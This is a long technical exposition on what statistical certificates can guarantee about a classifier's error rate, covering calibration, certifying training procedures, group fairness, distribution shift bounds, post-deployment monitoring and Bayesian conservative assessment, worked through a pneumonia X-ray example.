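Instead of a set, a classifier can report a probability, such as a 30% chance of pneumonia. Networks often produce poorly calibrated probabilities, so that far more or far fewer than 30% of the patients given a 30% chance have the disease. Engineers correct these probabilities with a separate labelled sample. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, asked which corrections can come with a distribution-free guarantee.

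Two popular methods, Platt scaling and temperature scaling, use a smooth curve to map each score to a corrected one. The curve always rises, so different scores never receive the same corrected value. Gupta and colleagues proved that no method with this property can guarantee, for every classifier and every D, an error that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. At 90% confidence, such a method can never guarantee an error below 20 percentage points.

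The reason is again that values do not repeat. Suppose every patient has a different score. In one world, each patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia. In another, the score determines whether the patient has pneumonia, but in a pattern as irregular as coin flips. Samples from the two worlds look the same, yet the calibrated probability for each score is 50% in the first and either 0% or 100% in the second.

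Binning avoids this by making the reported values repeat. The company divides the scores into a fixed number of ranges, called bins, and reports the share of pneumonia cases among the labelled patients in each one. It can use one part of the labelled sample to choose bins with roughly equal numbers of patients, and another part to compute the shares. With B bins and a confidence level of 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

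> √(2V × ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 × ln(3B/α) / N,

where N is the number of labelled cases in the bin and V is the variance of their labels, which is s(1 − s) if a share s of them have pneumonia. With ten bins of 1,000 cases each and 95% confidence, a reported 30% is accurate to within 7.1 percentage points, and a reported 1% to within 3.0. With 100 bins of 100 cases each, the limit for a reported 30% is 45 points, which is almost useless. An exact binomial calculation would give tighter limits, but finer bins would still make them wider.

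A calibrated 30% is the average risk of the patients in the bin, who may include some with a 5% risk and others with a 55% risk. The theorem about smooth curves shows that the accuracy of temperature scaling on real data depends on a property of D that the guarantee would have to assume. It doesn't show that temperature scaling works badly on real data.

### Certifying the training procedure

Suppose the company collects 10,000 new labelled X-rays every month and trains a new classifier on them from scratch. It would like to certify the training procedure once rather than certify every new model. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate these two tasks. A trained model is one fixed function, so its error rate is an average over new patients only. The procedure's error rate is also averaged over all the training samples it might receive.

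They study black-box tests, which can run the training program as often as they like, on real or invented data, and examine the models it produces. What they cannot do is analyse the program's code. The test must be valid for every training program and every D, so it may pass a procedure whose error rate is τ or more with a probability of at most α. The chance that it passes a better procedure, known as its power, is then at most about

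> α × (1 + (τ − R) / (M − τ))^(N/n).

Here R is the procedure's true error rate, and M is the highest error rate any classifier can have on D. M is 100% if every X-ray has one correct label. N is the number of labelled cases available, and n is the number in one training sample. The formula assumes infinitely many possible inputs or labels.

The table shows the limit when every model the procedure produces is in fact perfect and the company wants to establish with 95% confidence that the procedure's error rate is below 5%.

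| Labelled data available | Highest chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.3% |
| 12 months | 9.3% |
| 36 months | 32% |
| 59 months | 100% |

After a year, the company has 120,000 labelled X-rays and still has almost no chance of certifying a flawless procedure. A target of 1% would take almost 25 years of data.

The limit arises because a faulty training program can behave exactly like a flawless one on all the available data. Suppose a program returns a model that is always wrong if its training sample contains a rare trigger image, and a perfect model otherwise. If 5% of monthly samples contain a trigger, the procedure has an error rate of 5%. A whole year's data has a 54% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the tester cannot distinguish the faulty program from a flawless one. A test that passes the faulty program at most 5% of the time can therefore pass the flawless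 one at most 0.05/0.54, or 9.3%, of the time. Cross-validation does not help, because it only reshuffles the same images, and invented images do not help if the tester cannot guess what the triggers look like.

A simple test that comes close to the limit is to train one model on each month's data, try it on one additional X-ray, and count the errors. Using more test images would measure that month's model more precisely, but would give no information about the models that other samples would have produced.

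Luo and Barber show that it seldom helps to assume the training procedure is stable, meaning that removing one training example rarely changes an answer. With 10,000 training examples, the limit stays the same even if one removal is assumed to change whether the model is right on at most two new cases in 10,000. If the procedure is much more stable than that, all the models it produces have nearly the same error rate, so testing one of them is enough. Another way to avoid the limit is to analyse the training program, as the interval method of Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker does, so that method is not a black-box test.

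Testing each month's model before its release takes far fewer test images. If each model makes no errors on 548 fresh X-rays, the company can certify an error rate of at most 1% for each of twelve models, with 95% confidence that all twelve statements are true. This takes 6,576 images a year, but the company can't certify the thirteenth model until it has tested that one too.

Researchers face the same problem when they claim that one training method is better than another. They usually compare one trained model from each method on held-out data, which supports a claim about those two models. Luo and Barber prove similar limits for comparisons between the methods themselves.

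### Equal error rates across groups

A buyer may want the classifier to be equally accurate for every group. In *No-Free-Fairness* (June 2026), Than argues that some inequality is unavoidable and gives separate theorems for the task, the learning algorithm and the type of model.

The theorem about the task assumes that the classes overlap. Suppose 10% of patients have a lung condition that makes their X-rays ambiguous, so that every classifier is wrong for at least 20% of them, but everyone else can be classified perfectly. The lowest possible overall error rate is then 2%. If the two groups must have equal error rates, the classifier has to be wrong for at least 20% of all patients, including some it could have classified correctly. The same argument gives the theorem about model types, where no model of the chosen type can classify one of the groups well.

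The theorem about learning algorithms removes the overlap. It assumes two classes, inputs that need not repeat, one correct label per input, and a training sample of n examples. For any algorithm and any group size, there is some distribution D on which the ratio of the error rate outside the group to the error rate inside it is at least 1/4 on average. If the rate inside is below a chosen floor c, the ratio uses c instead. The proof applies the no-free-lunch argument to the patients outside the group, which gives an average error rate of at least 25% there.

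The proof establishes that no algorithm can guarantee a low error rate outside the group for every D. Than also takes the theorem as proof that learning from finite data makes unequal performance unavoidable, but this does not follow, because equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound. For example, a program that guesses at random is wrong half the time in every group, whatever D is.

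Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples. This conclusion rests on a lower bound of c(1 − p)/4 on the worst-case error rate, where p is the group's share of patients. But c is part of the fairness measure and doesn't constrain the algorithm. The bound is highest when c is 1, and it then applies to every algorithm at every sample size, whether or not fairness is required. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring the algorithm to succeed on every D.

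Than does not see the theorems as a reason to give up on fairness, and they still allow useful guarantees. A certificate can cap the error rate of each named group and allow the rates to differ below the cap. With five groups, 461 test cases from each, all classified correctly, would support a cap of 1% for all five at once, at 95% confidence. For the patients with ambiguous X-rays, no classifier can meet a cap below 20% unless it receives more information, such as a blood test result.

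## When the inputs in use differ from the inputs tested

Every guarantee computed from a sample, including the conformal ones, assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. A "distribution-free" guarantee allows any distribution, but still requires it to stay the same. For the X-ray classifier, D describes the company's archive. If the hospital's patients differ, the bound of 0.63% still holds for the archive but may not hold for the hospital.

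Such a difference is called distribution shift. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) cite several medical studies in which classifiers for diseases such as skin cancer or pneumonia did not generalize to new settings, often because of this shift.

### What can change

Theorists distinguish three kinds of shift, which can also occur together:

- In covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but patients with the same X-ray have the same risk of pneumonia as before. A hospital with older patients might be an example.
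- In label shift, pneumonia becomes more or less common, but it looks the same on an X-ray.
- In concept shift, the link between image and label changes. This happens if the archive counts only bacterial pneumonia as "pneumonia" and the hospital counts viral pneumonia too.

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 test patients had pneumonia, and the 50 errors were 32 missed cases and 18 false alarms. The classifier missed 3.2% of the patients with pneumonia and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. If 25% of the hospital's patients have pneumonia and nothing else changes, the error rate is 0.25 × 3.2% + 0.75 × 0.2%, or 0.95%, almost twice the 0.5% rate in the test.

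A change in the mix of images can raise the error rate much more. Suppose a different classifier gets every X-ray from a portable bedside machine wrong and every other X-ray right. Bedside X-rays make up 0.1% of the test images but 5% of the images in use. The error rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, even though the classifier and both kinds of image are the same. With 10 errors in 10,000 test images, the company could correctly certify that the error rate on its archive is at most 0.17%.

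### Adding the distance to the bound

Total variation distance limits how far the probability of any event can differ between two distributions, and making an error is an event, so

> error rate in use ≤ error rate on D + total variation distance.

If the distance between the archive and the hospital is 0.05, the company can certify an error rate in use of at most 0.63% + 5% = 5.63%, at 95% confidence. More testing would barely help, because even if the company knew that the error rate on D was exactly 0.5%, the bound would be 5.5%. To certify an error rate in use of at most 1%, the company would need a distance of at most 0.0037.

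The bedside example shows that no smaller bound is valid in general. The distance there is 0.049, so the bound is 0.1% + 4.9% = 5%, which is exactly the error rate in use.

For most shifts, however, the bound overstates the error rate. When only the share of pneumonia patients changes, from 10% to 25%, the distance is 0.15 and the bound is 15.6%, compared with a true error rate of 0.95%. A company willing to assume label shift can reduce the bound to about 1.4% by computing separate upper limits for missed cases and false alarms and combining them in the hospital's proportions. The 1.4% limit doesn't hold if pneumonia looks different at the hospital.

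### Estimating the distance

A certificate requires an upper limit on the distance, but samples readily give only lower limits. If a program labels 30% of the hospital's images and 10% of the archive's as "hospital", the distance is at least 0.2. A program's failure to tell the two collections apart doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better program might still succeed.

Suppose an image consists of 100 yes-or-no features. The archive produces all 2¹⁰⁰ possible images equally often, while the hospital produces only a randomly chosen half of them. The distance between the two distributions is 0.5, but their samples look alike until images start to repeat, which takes roughly 2⁵⁰ (a quadrillion) images. More generally, Klivans and colleagues note that even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number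 of dimensions.

The distance can also be large when the shift is harmless. If a new machine prints a small mark in the corner of every image, no hospital image ever occurs in the archive. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the classifier ignores the mark. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to total variation and similar measures.

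Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution can be expected to do well on another. One line of answers counts only the differences that matter to a chosen class of classifiers. The discrepancy distance of Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, is the largest change, from one distribution to the other, in how often two classifiers from the class disagree. It can be estimated from unlabelled images, with a sample size that depends on the richness of the class. The resulting bound has an extra term:

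> error rate in use ≤ error rate on D + discrepancy + λ.

Here λ is the lowest sum of error rates on D and in use that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Let g be that classifier. Whenever f is wrong about a hospital patient, either g is also wrong or f and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement at the hospital is at most their rate of disagreement on D plus the discrepancy. On D, they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

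λ is hard to quantify because it depends on the hospital's labels. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), quantifying it usually takes some labelled target data. Suppose 3% of patients in each place have viral pneumonia, which only the hospital counts as pneumonia. Every classifier is wrong about these patients in one place or the other, so λ is at least 3%, even if the two sets of images are identical and the discrepancy is zero. The discrepancy is also hard to compute, since the known algorithms take exponential time even for linear classifiers.

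### One set of images, two error rates

The hospital's unlabelled images cost almost nothing, but they are not enough to infer the error rate. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that doing so requires an assumption about the shift. Even someone who knew both D and the distribution of the new images exactly could not work out the error rate of an arbitrary classifier without an assumption strong enough to fix the probability of each label for each new image.

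The earlier table of 1,000 patients illustrates the problem. The best classifier there answers "pneumonia" only for dense shadows and has an error rate of 6%. Suppose a new hospital's images contain fewer clear X-rays and more shadows:

| X-ray | Patients at the new hospital | With pneumonia, under covariate shift | With pneumonia, under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 688 | 7 | 16 |
| Faint shadow | 157 | 63 | 96 |
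| Dense shadow | 155 | 148 | 152 |

Under covariate shift, an image with a given appearance is as likely as before to show pneumonia, and the classifier's error rate is 7.7%. Under label shift, pneumonia is twice as common but looks the same, and the error rate is 11.5%. Both explanations fit the images exactly, so any method that gets the error rate right under one gets it wrong under the other.

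Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical way to estimate the error rate on new images. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test images below it equals the test error rate, then use the share of new images below the same threshold as the estimate. If 50 of 10,000 archive images fall below the threshold and 300 of 10,000 hospital images do, the estimated error rate rises from 0.5% to 3%. In tests on image and text collections, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. By the theorem, they must still be wrong for some shifts, so they are not certificates.

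### Assumptions that do not suffice

The popular assumption of covariate shift, that the same labelling rule applies in the archive and at the hospital, is weaker than it appears. If none of the hospital's images ever occur in the archive, that rule can still give them any labels.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied algorithms that learn from labelled archive images and unlabelled hospital images. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small discrepancy between the two sets of images, and a small λ. Covariate shift with only one of the other two does not guarantee success. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a task that satisfies both of those assumptions but on which the algorithm has an error rate of at least 50% at least half the time.

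They also examined reweighting, which counts an archive image more heavily if images like it are common at the hospital. They found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and ruins it in the other.

A stronger assumption gives a usable certificate. Suppose covariate shift holds and every image is at least C times as common in the archive as at the hospital. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound

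> error rate in use ≤ error rate on D / C.

If C is 1/2, no image is more than twice as common at the hospital as in the test, so the error rate can at most double, and the bound rises from 0.63% to 1.26%. In the bedside example, C is 1/50, which gives the correct 5%. But the bound quickly becomes vacuous when some errors are unavoidable. With a Bayes error of 6% and a C of 1/50, it is 300%. Ben-David adds that learning the ratio from data may take unrealistically large samples.

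Knowing the ratio doesn't make learning easy either. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) assumed covariate shift, a C of at least 1/2, and a very simple class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the hospital. Even under these assumptions, the total number of labelled and unlabelled examples must grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs, an algorithm needs about 775,000 examples to reach a 10% error rate nine times out of ten. Most of these can be unlabelled hospital images.

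Either of two extra assumptions avoids this result. If the simple class also contains a perfect classifier for the archive, the archive's labelled images are enough, because an error rate near zero remains near zero after division by C. If labels rarely change between similar images, an algorithm can give each hospital image the label of the most similar archive image. But in Ben-David's guarantee for that algorithm, halving the error term that depends on sample size takes 2,048 times as many images when each image has ten features, and this multiple grows with the number of features.

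A simpler solution is to label some of the hospital's own images. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 of them, that supports an error rate of at most 1% at the hospital, with no assumption about how its images differ from the archive's.

### Certificates for every distribution within a distance

A company can also choose a distance and certify the error rate on every distribution within it. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Its square is 1 minus the sum of √(pq) over all outcomes, where p and q are the outcome's two probabilities. If e is the error rate on D and ρ is the chosen distance, then, as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √e,

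> error rate in use ≤ e + 2(1 − ρ²)√(t × e(1 − e)) + t(1 − 2e), where t = ρ²(2 − ρ²).

The formula needs no information about the classifier's internals, so it works for large networks. Weber and colleagues used it to give the first non-vacuous certificates of this kind for ImageNet. The table below applies the formula to the X-ray classifier's bound of 0.63%. For comparison, the last two columns show a label shift of the same size.

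| Hellinger distance | Certified limit for every shift | Share with pneumonia, if only that changes | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63% | 10% | 0.50% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 15% | 0.64% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 20% | 0.80% |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 32% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 23.6% | 46% | 1.6% |

The certified limit is much higher than the error rate under label shift because it also covers the worst shift at the same distance, which specifically makes the misclassified images more common. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they also found it when they generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for image and text datasets.

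The limit is close to the true error rate when the shift resembles the worst case. In one experiment, Weber and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colours revealed the correct label, then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a tenth of the digits have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.23. For a classifier with no errors on the original digits, the formula gives a limit of 10%, which is the classifier's true error rate if it gets every swapped digit wrong.

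Hellinger distance is a poor predictor of harm. The bedside shift, at a distance of 0.137, raised the error rate fiftyfold, while the change from 10% to 25% pneumonia, at 0.142, less than doubled it.

In practice, whoever issues the certificate chooses ρ, because estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem, according to Weber and colleagues. A seller therefore has a reason to choose a small value, though a small value is not necessarily wrong. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out that a certified limit can hold even when the true distribution is farther away than the chosen distance, since many shifts do no harm.

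The Wasserstein distance is better suited to small changes in every image, because it measures how far images must move on average to turn one distribution into the other. Kumar and colleagues certify a classifier that adds random noise to an image's colours before classifying it. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the images shift by ε on average, accuracy falls by at most erf(ε / (2√2 σ)), where erf is a standard function related to the bell curve. An average shift of a tenth of σ lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a shift of σ lowers it by at most 38. The bound holds even if some images shift much further than the average, but it assumes that every image keeps its label, so it does not cover changes in how common pneumonia is.

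Other Wasserstein certificates need a limit on how fast the loss can rise as an input moves. In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) explains that the exact worst case is generally intractable, that a single limit for the whole network is often too conservative, and that approximations based on the local slope are not true upper bounds. Chu replaces the straight line implied by a single limit with the lowest concave curve above the actual growth of the loss. The resulting bound was tighter in a regression experiment, but the user still has to choose the distance.

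The distance between the tested inputs and the inputs in use must be very small to rule out a large increase in rare failures. A total variation distance of 0.0001 can raise a failure rate from one in a million to about one in ten thousand. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves a related result about severity. In its construction, the KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can both be below 0.00005 while the severity exceeded by one outcome in a million rises from 13.8 to at least 23.8.

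### Algorithms that test their own assumption

Many learning algorithms come with guarantees that hold only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. In testable learning, the algorithm first runs a test on the data. It then either issues its guarantee or reports that the test failed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended this idea to distribution shift. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the deployment distribution, and it must meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

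- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier it returns has an error rate of at most ε in use.
- Completeness: if the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Completeness is needed because an algorithm that always rejected would be sound but useless. The algorithm may also accept when the distributions differ, provided the difference does not affect its classifier, so it does not have to estimate the total variation distance between them.

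For example, suppose each patient is a point in the plane, the training points form a round bell curve centred on the origin, and a straight line through the origin separates patients with pneumonia from the rest. If the training data fix the angle of the line to within one degree, only the points in two thin wedges have uncertain labels. The wedges contain 1.1% of the training distribution. The algorithm measures the share of new patients who fall in the wedges, accepts if it is about 1%, and rejects if it is 30%. This argument assumes that the same line is correct at the hospital.

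A more general method checks that the average of every product of up to k features is nearly the same in the old and new data, then fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough averages match, two polynomials that are close on the old data are also close on the new data. With 50 features, the number of averages to check rises from about 316,000 for k = 4 to about 75 billion for k = 10.

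The running time depends on the class of classifiers. For d features and linear boundaries through the origin, it is polynomial in d and 1/ε under suitable assumptions about the training inputs. For general linear boundaries and normally distributed inputs, it is d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), provided some boundary classifies both the training inputs and the inputs in use perfectly. For convex regions, any such algorithm takes time exponential in d, whereas ordinary learning can be done in time exponential in roughly √d. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee must also allow for error proportional to λ, which the algorithm cannot measure.

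*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms that reject a whole batch of new data with algorithms that decline to classify individual inputs. When the training distribution can be anything, an efficient algorithm of either type can be converted into an efficient algorithm of the other type. The conversion from batches to individual inputs divides the inputs into regions. The new algorithm declines to classify inputs in regions that contain almost only new data, and uses the batch algorithm's classifier in regions where that algorithm accepts.

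The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, the task is at least as hard for linear classifiers as a long-standing problem in learning theory that had no known efficient algorithm when the paper appeared. The difficulty disappears if, before receiving the new data, the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. This is somewhat surprising, because a 2025 result cited in the paper shows that such requests do not help in testable learning without shift.

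Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, addresses a weakness in the original guarantee when no classifier is perfect. That guarantee allows an error rate of λ, plus the lowest error rate in the class on the training distribution, plus ε. If the distribution hasn't shifted and the best classifier has an error rate of 6%, λ is 12%. Ignoring ε, the guarantee then allows an error rate of 18%, three times the best possible.

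Stavropoulos instead requires that, for every classifier g in the class, the new classifier's rate of disagreement with g on the new inputs exceed g's error rate on the training data by at most ε. An algorithm can check this without any new labels, and it reduces the error guarantee to λ + ε, or about 12% in the example. When there is no shift, a known procedure can turn algorithms that meet this requirement into ones whose error is within ε of the best possible, which is 6% in the example. Lower bounds on the running time of ordinary learning therefore apply here too. For linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, a broad family of algorithms takes time at least d raised to a power proportional to 1/ε.

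### What monitoring can detect

After the sale, the hospital can watch for changes. Suppose it takes 100,000 X-rays a year, or about 274 a day. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 10% to 25%, the number of images the classifier flags will rise from about 27 a day to about 67, which is obvious within a day or two. The hospital cannot tell from this count whether the classifier has become less accurate. If it starts to count viral pneumonia as pneumonia, neither the images nor the flags change, so it cannot detect the new errors from unlabelled data, however much it collects.

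*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tries to estimate a deployed model's current performance by separating changes in the population from changes in how its input features are produced. For an X-ray classifier, a shift toward older patients would be the first kind of change, and new scanner software would be the second. The method applies the observed changes to old labelled data and measures the model's performance on the result. In controlled experiments, treating the two kinds of change separately generally improved the estimates. The estimates still depend on observing and modelling the changes correctly.

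Labels allow the hospital to measure errors directly, but only after they have happened. Suppose doctors check 100 randomly chosen X-rays each week and raise an alarm if the classifier got at least four wrong. At the certified error rate of 0.63%, this rule produces a false alarm about once in five years. If the error rate jumps to 5%, the alarm comes after 1.3 weeks on average, by which time the classifier has made about 130 errors. If the rate only doubles, to 1.26%, the average wait is 26 weeks, during which the classifier reads about 50,000 X-rays. Checking more X-rays each week would shorten the wait, but if a laboratory takes two weeks to confirm each diagnosis, every alarm comes two weeks later.

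## What a Bayesian certificate adds and what it assumes

A hospital with one classifier and one certificate wants to know the probability that this classifier meets the standard. It can't get that probability from the confidence level alone, because the confidence level is a property of the procedure that produced the certificate.

### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% probability

Suppose developers submit 1,000 classifiers to a testing body, and 100 of them meet its standard. Its test passes 80% of the classifiers that meet the standard and 5% of those that don't.

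| | Submitted | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the standard | 100 | 80 |
| Fail the standard | 900 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

Of the 125 certified classifiers, 45 (36%) fail the standard, even though the test passed only 5% of the bad classifiers, as guaranteed. The 36% depends on how many bad classifiers the developers submit. If half of the 1,000 met the standard, only about 6% of the certified classifiers would fail it, and if just ten met it, about 86% would.

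Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two meanings of "95% confidence" in a bound on a failure rate in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In the classical sense, if the true rate were above the bound, a test record this good would occur with at most 5% probability. In the Bayesian sense, the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, given the evidence and what the assessor believed beforehand. Philosophers call this second kind of probability a credence.

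### A certificate that starts from a prior

A Bayesian error-rate certificate gives an upper bound on the error rate on D that holds with a probability of, say, 95%, given a particular prior and the test results. The bound comes from the posterior distribution, which we calculate by multiplying the prior probability of each possible error rate by the probability of the test results given that rate, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1.

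Beta distributions make this easy. A Beta(a, b) prior gives an error rate p a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The probability of k errors in n independent cases is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so

> Beta(a, b) prior + k errors in n cases → Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior.

The numbers a and b therefore act roughly like counts of errors and correct answers from an earlier test. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely.

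The X-ray classifier made 50 errors in 10,000 cases, so a uniform prior gives a Beta(51, 9951) posterior, which has 95% of its probability below 0.63%. The distribution-free bound was also 0.63%, but the Bayesian statement is about this classifier rather than the procedure. It also assumes that, before the test, an error rate between 90% and 91% was as likely as one between 0% and 1%, which few people would believe about a trained product.

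### What a clean record predicts

After n cases without an error, the uniform prior gives the next m cases this chance of being clean too:

> (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, the chance of no errors in the next m cases is just over one half. After 10,000 X-rays classified without error, the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.03%, but the next 10,000 have only about an even chance of containing no errors. These results are compatible because even an error rate of 0.01% produces one error in 10,000 cases on average.

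*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for software that runs continuously. If an assessor starts with a flat prior over failure rates and then sees the software run for t hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another t hours without one. The assessor would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

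They then asked how strong a prior would have to be to make up for a shorter test. Suppose the median time to failure must be a million hours, and the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing. Before the test, one prior that leads to the required conclusion gives the software a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raises this to 50%. Under the other prior they tried, the chance was 49.9% before the test, so the test added even less.

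Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built a system that reliable, nobody would know until it had been used a great deal. People later read the paper as setting a fixed limit on what can be claimed, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, because what an assessor can claim depends on the system and the evidence. They also noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test equipment and the checking of answers then mattered more.

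### One record, three priors

Suppose three assessors watch a classifier label 1,000 X-rays without an error, and each calculates the probability that its error rate is at most 0.1%. The first expects an error rate of about 1% and uses a Beta(2, 198) prior. The second uses a uniform prior. The third has seen an earlier version do well on about 3,000 cases and uses a Beta(1, 3000) prior.

| Prior | Claim true, before the test | Claim true, after the test | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Next 1,000 cases all clean |
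|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 198) | 1.7% | 34% | 0.40% | 30% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.1% | 63% | 0.30% | 50% |
| Beta(1, 3000) | 95% | 98% | 0.075% | 80% |

Only the third assessor would certify the claim at 95%, and that assessor was already 95% sure before the test. The uniform prior is less cautious than its starting probability of 0.1% suggests. After the test, it gives the claim a much higher probability than the first assessor's prior does, because it puts nearly all its weight on high error rates, which 1,000 clean cases rule out. The first assessor's prior puts more weight on rates near 1%, which are harder to rule out.

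After 10,000 cases without a failure, all three assessors would give the claim a probability above 99.9%. The choice of prior matters most when the claimed failure rate is too low to test with the available data, such as one failure in a billion cases.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Hardly anyone could defend every detail of a prior such as Beta(2, 198). In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs and reports the least favourable conclusion from any prior consistent with them.

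Suppose a company can justify only the belief that the error rate is at most ε with probability θ, and it wants to claim that the rate is at most some larger number b. Zhao and colleagues proved which prior is worst. After a clean test, it puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and everything else just above b. A clean record favours low error rates, so the evidence is weakest when the good classifiers are as bad as the belief allows and the bad ones are only just bad. After n clean cases, the probability that the claim is true is therefore at least

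> θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

For the X-ray classifier, let ε be 0.01% and b be 0.1%. To reach 95%, the company needs 830 clean cases if θ is 90%, 3,270 if it is 50%, and 5,710 if it is 10%. Under the ordinary rule for clean records, it needs about 3,000 for the same bound at 95% confidence.

Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation by Kalra and Paddock required 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

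The formula never supports a claim stricter than ε, however long the record without failures, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. Failures also sharply increase the mileage the method requires. With one death on record, a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles requires 1.15 billion miles under the uniform prior and 3.88 billion under the conservative method even with θ at 90%.

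The details of a full prior can greatly reduce the testing needed for a certificate, even if nobody has argued for them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) started from a calculation with a uniform prior, in which 4,602 failure-free demands on a program give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate and let the rest of the prior vary. Reaching the same confidence then required between about 39,000 and 47,000 failure-free demands, depending on where they divided the ranges.

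A prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that yields the most pessimistic estimate of the error rate may not yield the most pessimistic prediction for the next thousand cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses a worst-case prior for a different claim will get a result that is too optimistic.

### Two kinds of error in one classifier

Conservative inference has recently been extended to learned classifiers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. They ask whether it matters if the log records that an error occurred but not which kind.

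Whether the log records the kind of error makes no difference until an error occurs. Suppose the monitor makes one error, and the assessor's stated beliefs concern only its total error rate. If the log doesn't record the kind of error, the worst-case probability that the monitor is good can return to 95% after enough further clean cases. If the log records a missed danger, that probability drops to zero and stays there, because the stated beliefs allow a prior under which good monitors only ever raise false alarms, and under that prior a single missed danger proves that the monitor is not good.

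An assessor can avoid this by also justifying a small minimum rate for each kind of error. Recovery is then possible but slow. In one illustrative case, the monitor classified about 900 billion inputs correctly before its first error, and then needed about 10 trillion more to recover. An analysis that ignored the kind of error required about a thousandth as many. The less detailed log therefore leads to a more favourable conclusion, even though both analyses are "conservative". The same problem would arise for a pneumonia classifier whose log did not separate missed cases from false alarms.

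### Where a prior could come from

Records of earlier products are one source of prior evidence. Suppose a development method has produced n products, all successful, and the assessor started with a uniform prior over its success rate. The chance that the next product succeeds is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is weak support for an extreme claim and assumes the new product resembles the old ones. They knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects, and retraining a network on new data raises the same difficulty.

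Records can also show which error rates are implausibly low. Salako and Muhammad suggest setting a minimum error rate from the measured errors of comparable classifiers or from an estimate of the Bayes error. If overlap between the classes makes an error rate below 0.5% impossible, a prior should give such rates zero probability.

A second source is an argument about the design. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a claim such as "this system is safe". They explain the certification of aircraft software partly by engineers' strong confidence in it before testing. With such confidence, n hours without failure can make another 10n likely, whereas without it they give only even odds of another n.

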